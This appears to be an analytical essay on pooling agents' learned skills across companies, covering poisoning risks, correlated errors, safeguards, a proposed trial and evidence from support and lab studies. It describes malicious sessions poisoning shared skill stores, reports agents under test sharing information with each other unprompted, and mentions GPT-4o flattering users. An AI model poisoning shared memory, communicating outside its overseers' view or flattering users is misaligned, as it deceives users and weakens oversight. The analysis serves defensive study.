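Malicious sessions can corrupt a shared skill. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *When Experience Becomes Instruction*, found that when a tenth of the sessions in SkillClaw's pool were malicious, the harmful behaviour got into the shared skill in 546 of 600 trials. They had switched off the system's optional quality checks, and they examined only the text of the skills, not what agents would have done with it. The result shows the risk of pooling without checks, but it doesn't measure how many of these edits the overnight test would have stopped. A test that checks only whether the task succeeds could miss an instruction that causes harm without affecting the task, as the official check missed the borrowed tokens.

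A bad note in a shared store may spread faster than each agent's own safety checks can contain it, according to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory. Every agent trusts the store, so each one that reads the note may act on it or pass it on. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same kind of spread through messages between agents and shared files. Patel raises the same problem for lessons pooled in a model's weights.

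Agents may also exchange information that nobody has submitted for checking. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that in July 2026 agents under test had shared information with one another on a large scale without being asked to.

### Mistakes that everyone makes at once

Honest mistakes become more serious when everyone relies on the same source. Suppose each of the 100 companies writes its own rule for failed payments, and each rule has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. On average, five companies will have a wrong rule, and the chance that 20 or more do is less than one in a million. If all 100 use a single rule with the same 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the expected number is still five, but there is a 5 per cent chance that every company has a wrong rule.

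OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter users was a mistake of this kind. Different models can share mistakes too. In Gong and colleagues' test, six general models never used the lowest tier, so they were all wrong about every pitch that belonged there. Patel says there are fewer than five prominent AI "minds" and they resemble each other because they trained on roughly the same data. He expects them to diverge once they learn from different experience. Pooling lessons would work against such divergence among the copies used by any one provider's customers.

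Neither SkillClaw nor FedSkillGit measured whether agents with the same skill began to fail on the same tasks, which average scores can't reveal. This is a particular concern for SkillClaw, which used Qwen3-Max for every role. If the model misinterprets a type of request, the agent can get the answer wrong, the editor can write the misinterpretation into the skill, and the judge can approve it. A different model, or a check on what happened afterwards, would be more likely to catch the error.

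A shared rule also removes some of the evidence that could correct it. When companies follow different rules, people can compare how well their payments recover. If every company checks the tax profile first, nobody finds out whether checking the card first would have been quicker.

### Checking, tracing and undoing a change

Developers can borrow several safeguards from ordinary software. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 36 practical systems and 51 academic papers, recommends testing a change before it enters a shared library, because a fix for one task can spread new failures to other agents. SkillClaw does this with its overnight comparison, FedSkillGit with its vote, and Meta with its replayed cases. When companies pool lessons, each should also be able to refuse a change that fails its own tests, even if the change improves the average result.

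A lesson is easier to judge when it can be traced to its source. If the tax rule is based on 30 sessions, it matters whether they came from 30 companies or from one. Chen and colleagues tested a safeguard based on the variety of sources behind a change, but only in a pilot. Xia and colleagues also propose recording which versions of which skills were used in each run. After a bad update, a company could use this record to find the affected customers.

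A developer can limit the damage further by releasing a change to a few companies first. If a wrong rule does visible harm in one in 100 cases where agents use it, about 300 uses give a 95 per cent chance of seeing the harm at least once. Agents would quickly use a common rule that many times. A rule they use in only one request in 10,000 would need three million requests, so a short trial with a few companies would reveal very little about it.

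If a change turns out badly, the developer can restore the previous version of the file, and every agent that loads it goes back to normal. Restoring the file doesn't reverse refunds that agents made in the meantime or undo the leak of a secret to a competitor.

Existing systems are weakest at this kind of follow-up. Xia and colleagues compared eight of them with a reference design that covers how skills are supplied and used, how agents' actions are controlled, and how evidence and feedback are recorded. They found 15 places where a system met a requirement only partly or could not be shown to meet it, and 14 of them concerned evidence and feedback.

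### A trial between real companies

Experiments with simulated users can't settle whether pooling works between strangers, because the users have no secrets and little to disagree about. A trial could recruit 60 companies that use the same support agent but have different billing systems and policies. Researchers would assign 20 of them at random to each of three arrangements for six months:

- each company's agents learn only from their own sessions;
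- the companies pool written procedures that have passed a privacy filter;
- the companies use the same kind of pool, but each can reject a shared rule or give its own rule priority.

To measure the gain on new requests, the researchers would check whether each customer's next payment went through. To detect leaks, every company would plant a few invented facts in its records, such as a product that doesn't exist, and the researchers would look for them in the shared files and in other companies' answers. They would also rerun each company's old cases after every update and publish the results for the companies that lost most, as well as the average.

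With the companies' consent, the researchers could add a few harmless but wrong lessons to the pools and time how long somebody takes to notice and remove each one. They could also count how often several companies fail on the same kind of request in the same week, and compare this with the same count for the companies that learn alone.

The same trial has to measure gains, leaks and regressions, because a change that improves one can easily make another worse. A filter that removed every country, product and date would prevent most leaks, but it might also remove the condition that made the tax rule worth sharing.

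## How much shared expertise would add to what AI systems can do

Even if companies could pool every lesson safely, a lesson would help only when the same problem came up again. The benefit depends on how often that happens, how many such problems there are, and how often agents use the lessons available to them. Nobody has measured all of this for a large group of working agents, so the following calculation uses invented numbers.

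### One problem in 10,000 requests

Suppose the tax problem comes up in one support request out of 10,000, and a human worker handles 2,000 requests a year. Her chance of meeting the problem at least once in a year is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

A thousand instances working at the same rate handle two million requests and meet the problem about 200 times, or roughly every other day.

Meeting the problem is only the start. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the system records the lesson correctly, an 80 per cent chance that an instance finds it when it is needed, and an 80 per cent chance that the instance then applies it correctly. The lesson helps in a share of cases equal to

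0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32

or about 64 of the 200. The 0.5 may look too low, since an instance that fails to record the lesson is soon followed by another with the same opportunity. But the instances may all fail for the same reason. If nobody ever tells them whether the next payment went through, the two-hundredth learns no more than the first.

By comparison, if 1,000 people never forgot anything but never talked to each other, only about 19 of the 200 cases in their first year would reach somebody who had seen the problem before. Sharing would help more than three times as often, even though it loses two thirds of the benefit.

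After ten years, 86 per cent of the workers would have met the tax problem at least once. That share would reach 32 per cent in just under two years. On these numbers, sharing gives a new instance the equivalent of nearly two years' experience with this problem on its first day, which is useful but well short of a veteran's ten.

The 80 per cent chance of finding the lesson is probably too high for a pool as large as the public skill collections, where even the best search missed about a third of the right files. It may be too low for a company that loads a short list of rules into every session. The overall figure of 0.32 is not far from the result on SkillsBench, where experts' skills prevented about a quarter of failures, though the two figures measure different things. The calculation leaves out wrong lessons, which would cause the same mistake in many of the 200 cases.

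### Why each additional copy adds less

Solving the tax problem improves the answer to at most one request in 10,000. Sharing expertise can make a large difference only if there are many problems like this one.

Suppose the frequency of the *k*-th most common problem is proportional to 1/*k*². The second is then a quarter as common as the first, and the tenth is a hundredth as common. After *N* requests, the instances will have met most problems that come up more often than once in *N* requests, which are roughly the √*N* most common. The problems after the first *K* make up a share of the work roughly proportional to 1/*K*, so the share that no instance has met is roughly proportional to 1/√*N*. A more exact calculation gives about 0.7/√*N*.

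| Experience | Requests handled | Share of work made up of problems never met (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One worker, one year | 2,000 | 1.5 |
| One worker, 40 years | 80,000 | 0.24 |
| 100 instances, one year | 200,000 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 instances, one year | 2,000,000 | 0.05 |
| 100,000 instances, one year | 200,000,000 | 0.005 |

A hundred times as much experience cuts the unfamiliar share to a tenth. But the first 1,000 instances reduce that share by almost 1.5 percentage points, and the next 99,000 reduce it by less than 0.05.

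Patel guessed at a similar pattern in December 2025. He expected each of the first 1,000 AI consultants to learn a great deal from its work and each of the next 1,000 to learn less. He doubted that the millionth would see anything important that the other 999,999 had missed. He said he would not be surprised if the benefit followed a power law in the number of instances, which means that doubling the instances would always change the benefit by the same proportion. The formula 0.7/√*N* is also a power law.

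The returns diminish more slowly in jobs with more rare problems. If the frequencies fell only as 1/*k*^1.2, problems that one worker hadn't met in her first year would make up 31 per cent of the work. A thousand instances would reduce that to 10 per cent, a far larger gain than in the table. Research probably resembles this second case more than payroll support does, because new questions keep replacing old ones.

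Problems that an agent can't handle matter more in long jobs, even if they are rare. Suppose a job has 100 steps, and an agent fails if any step involves such a problem. If 1.5 per cent of steps involve one, the agent finishes about 22 per cent of jobs. If only 0.05 per cent do, it finishes about 95 per cent. This calculation exaggerates the difference, because it assumes that an agent never solves an unfamiliar problem by thinking it through.

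Most of this gain disappears if shared lessons work only 32 per cent of the time. An agent that knew everything a worker with one year's experience had encountered, and relied on the pool for the rest, would finish only about 34 per cent of jobs. Adding 99,000 more instances would raise this to about 35 per cent, while recording every lesson correctly would raise it to about 55 per cent. Beyond the first thousand or so instances, a developer in this example should spend on better recording and retrieval rather than on collecting more experience.

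### A tool trained on the best support workers

The most direct evidence on the value of shared expertise comes from human support workers. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 of them at a large company that sells business software. Most worked in the Philippines and used chat to answer technical questions from small American firms. A typical session lasted 40 minutes, and workers spent most of that time finding out what was wrong.

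The company gave some of the workers an AI assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The assistant's developer had trained the model further on past chats labelled with their outcomes, such as whether the worker had solved the problem and how long it took. The training gave extra weight to chats by top performers. During a chat, the assistant suggested replies and linked to relevant technical documents, but the worker could ignore them.

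The workers got access at different times, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared each worker's results before and after getting access with those of coworkers over the same months. After accounting for experience and for differences between workers, they found that the assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 per cent. A simpler comparison gave a higher figure, 24 per cent, partly because the workers who got access were already better. An earlier randomised pilot with about 50 workers showed similar effects, but the records no longer identified its control group, so the researchers had to use all workers without access as the comparison.

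Almost all the benefit went to weaker and newer workers. The least skilled fifth solved 36 per cent more problems per hour. The most skilled fifth did not become significantly more productive, and they solved a slightly smaller share of problems and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Workers with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as workers with more than six months' experience who did not.

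This is consistent with the assistant passing on the habits of the best workers, who had nothing to learn from their own methods. That would also explain why workers who followed its suggestions most closely in their first month gained close to 25 per cent, while those who followed them least gained about 10 per cent, and why weak workers' writing became more like that of strong workers. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the similarity between the two groups' writing rose from 0.55 to 0.61. For comparison, strong workers' own messages from before and after they got the assistant had a similarity of 0.67.

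None of this proves that the extra weight on top performers mattered. A tool trained equally on everybody's successful chats might also have helped beginners most, since they had the most to learn, and the links to documents would have saved them time in any case. To separate these explanations, the company would have had to give some workers a version trained without the extra weight. In their 2023 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues called the evidence that the tool spread tacit knowledge "suggestive", which still seems right.

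### What happened during outages

Technical faults sometimes cut workers off from the assistant for minutes or hours. During these outages, their chats were still about 15 to 25 per cent shorter than before they had the assistant. The workers had apparently learned some of the expertise themselves, because if they had only been copying the assistant's suggestions, they should have slowed to their old speed.

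Workers who lost the assistant in an outage after one month were barely faster than before they had it, but those who lost it after three months were clearly faster. Only workers who had initially followed its suggestions closely improved in this way. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think these workers learned by trying unfamiliar replies and seeing how customers reacted. The estimates are rough because outages were rare and may have happened during easier chats. The researchers could also measure only how long these chats lasted, not whether the worker had solved the problem.

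AI help doesn't always leave people more skilled. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review of trials, describes one in which 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 learned programming, some with help from OpenAI's Codex. Those with Codex did far better during practice, by 1.67 standard deviations, but on a test without it immediately afterwards they scored 61.3 per cent, compared with 62.9 per cent for the others. They may have scored no higher because Codex could do the exercises for them, whereas a support worker still had to conduct the conversation and watch how it went.

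### Moderately rare problems

The assistant shortened chats by 14 per cent on moderately rare problems, compared with about 10 per cent on the most common subjects, payroll and account access, and 11 per cent on the rarest. Among subjects that were equally common overall, it helped each worker most with those that worker had seen least often. These results match the hypothetical calculation, because pooled experience helps most when the pool contains many examples of a problem and the individual has seen few. When the assistant had too little data on a subject, it offered no suggestions.

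Two subjects made up half of all chats in the study, and 16 made up more than 90 per cent. But a subject such as "payroll and taxes" covers many different problems, so these figures can't show how many rare problems there are.

The 15 per cent gain is a poor forecast of what sharing would add to today's AI agents, partly because GPT-3 is so old. The gain also came mostly from bringing weak workers closer to strong ones, and identical instances of one model don't differ in ability. Patel similarly noted that people differ enormously in how much value they add, while AI models at any one time are about equally capable. Instances that start with the same weights and instructions can learn from one another only what some have encountered and others haven't. They need human experts or a better model to gain expertise that none of them has.

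Pooling human experts' knowledge can also discourage them from contributing more. The strongest workers followed the assistant more and more, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their chats, which provided its later training data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign that the assistant had got worse during the study, since workers who joined later gained about as much in their first month as earlier ones had. The researchers suggest that companies may need to pay people for the training data they produce as well as for the customers they help.

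### Novices in a biology laboratory

A trial in a biology laboratory had a much less encouraging result, although it used far stronger models. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). One group could use the internet but no language models, and the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that represent the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks or use the equipment.

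The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2 per cent) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent).

So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI models and 19 per cent without. Given the internet group's actual success rate, they calculated that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they combined all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. That range includes moderate harm, no effect and a large benefit.

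People with models did get further through the work. A larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner.

Cell culture is thought to depend on tacit skills, such as keeping samples sterile and judging by eye whether cells are healthy, but more than half of the internet group managed it without a teacher. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, possibly because a video can show what written advice can't.

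### Bad advice or clumsy hands

Some readers took the laboratory trial as proof that tacit knowledge still blocks beginners. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans checked this claim for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026) by reading the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on the DNA task, where participants had to choose the right pieces from a set before assembling anything. Choosing requires no manual skill, since the right pieces can be identified from their sequences.

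In the original count, 56 people in the model group had asked for the right pieces but only 12 completed the task, so the difficulty seemed to be in the manual work. But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, some of them wrong. The notebooks showed that 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more used a method that could not have worked. That left 29 who could have succeeded, of whom 12 did. The success rate at the bench was therefore 41 per cent, rather than the 21 per cent implied by the original count.

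The higher figure may still overstate novices' manual skills, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. But it shows that much of the failure came before any delicate work began. Rodriguez and colleagues attribute much of this early failure to wrong advice from the models. They found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

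One of the trial's organisers adds, in a commentary published by METR (2026), that such a trial measures the users' skill as well as the model's. Many of these users may have been slow to learn what a model could do. For example, 40 per cent of the model group never sent a model a picture of their work. Yet people who used the models more, or sent them more pictures, were not clearly more successful at growing cells.

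### Later evidence from biology

Better results come mostly from tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with models did better than novices with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also found that novices with access to models can succeed at hard tasks in a real laboratory, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. That finding alone doesn't show how much the models helped, because novices without them sometimes succeed too, as they did at growing cells in the 2025 trial.

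No trial seems to have repeated the laboratory experiment with 2026 models, and in November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues still wrote of such studies as something for the future. Professional scientists report a similar gap between computer work and laboratory work. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

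Part of that gap may come from a lack of rules of thumb. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) tested whether AI agents can choose the next experiment. They took 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories, gave the agents everything the laboratory knew at the time, and marked each answer against 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory had done next. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the criteria.

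The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge but failed to use it. A written heuristic works much like such a hint, so this is promising. But someone who writes a hint for a test already knows the answer, while a shared rule has to be written before the case arises. The marking also treats the laboratory's choice as correct, and Reilly and colleagues work for Gamow Labs, a company in this field.

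### Why support workers gained and novices did not

An assistant built on GPT-3 produced a clear gain in 2020 and 2021, while much stronger models produced no significant gain in 2025. Model strength therefore can't explain why the two studies' results differ.

The size of the studies explains some of the difference in their results. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had three million chats, enough to detect a small change in speed, whereas Hong and colleagues had 153 people and counted only those who finished three difficult tasks.

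The participants also differed in what they already knew. Support workers could use a suggested reply at once because they already knew how to talk to customers. The laboratory novices were more like Patel's saxophone students, since they had to turn written advice into unfamiliar movements. They also had to work out what to ask, and they often could not tell a good answer from a bad one. The support assistant made suggestions without being asked, and the workers knew enough to reject most of them.

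The assistant had also learned, from thousands of chats with the same company's customers, which replies had worked there. The laboratory models had no record of what had worked in that laboratory, even during the trial. Twelve people in the model group completed the task, which showed that they had found the right pieces of DNA, while 27 others in the group were using wrong ones. A single shared sentence could have corrected those 27. The trial tested how well general models teach without shared experience, so its result gives little evidence about how much pooling experience could add.

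The study of human support workers is more relevant to an AI support agent than the laboratory trial is, because support work involves only text and software. The trial applies better to jobs in which a person has to carry out the model's advice by hand.

### Whether the leading developer would pull further ahead

Patel thinks that learning from use would help whichever developer is already ahead. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026, he argued that the best model attracts more users with harder and more valuable work, and that their feedback improves the model, which attracts still more users. He also expects developers to release their best models sooner. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it to the public only in June. If models learned mainly from their users, he says, such a delay would give competitors four months of learning.

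Diminishing returns limit this advantage. Suppose the leader's agents have handled two million requests and a rival's have handled 200,000. If problem frequencies fall as 1/*k*², unfamiliar problems make up 0.05 per cent of the leader's work and 0.15 per cent of the rival's. Once both have a hundred times as much experience, the shares are 0.005 and 0.015 per cent. The leader's share is still a third of the rival's, but hardly any customer would notice the difference. In a job with many more rare problems, where frequencies fall as 1/*k*^1.2, the gap would be larger and would shrink more slowly, from about 10 per cent against 14 to about 5 against 7.

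A four-month delay would matter even less in the long run. If two developers gained experience at the same steady rate, the one that started four months earlier would have 28 months' experience when the other had 24. The share of problems unfamiliar to it would then be only about 7 per cent smaller than its competitor's. The delay would matter more if customers chose a supplier in the early months and found it hard to leave.

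Patel expects that. He points out that a programmer can now start a project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Claude Code without losing anything. Once a model has spent months learning about a company, he says, replacing it would be like firing an experienced employee and training a new one, and AI developers could charge high prices to customers who didn't want to start again.

Written skills weaken this argument. A company that keeps its lessons in skill files can give them to another developer's model the same day, and the files on SkillsBench helped every model that used them. If the company owns the file that contains the tax rule, it has little reason to stay with its supplier just to keep that rule.

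Lessons stored in the weights are harder to move to another supplier, but the company may still have the records they came from. Patel himself wrote in December 2025 that a truly capable AI worker could read a company's entire Slack and Drive "in minutes". If so, a rival's model could read the logs of its predecessor's work just as fast, and switching suppliers would be much less like firing an employee. A company that wants to be able to switch would therefore benefit from a contract that lets it keep those logs and use them to train its next supplier's model.

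Past experience is also evidence against a runaway leader. Patel notes that people expected similar feedback loops from chat users and from model-generated training data, yet competition became fiercer. He suspects that rivals caught up through rumours, reverse engineering and staff moving between laboratories. These channels would spread a new learning method, but not the lessons that one developer's model had already learned with it.

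The leader would also need its customers' permission to train on their work, which businesses do not give by default. The advantage Patel describes would therefore be strongest for a developer that has this permission in a field with many rare problems and skills that are hard to write down. It would be weak in billing support, where a rival could copy the tax rule from a single sentence.
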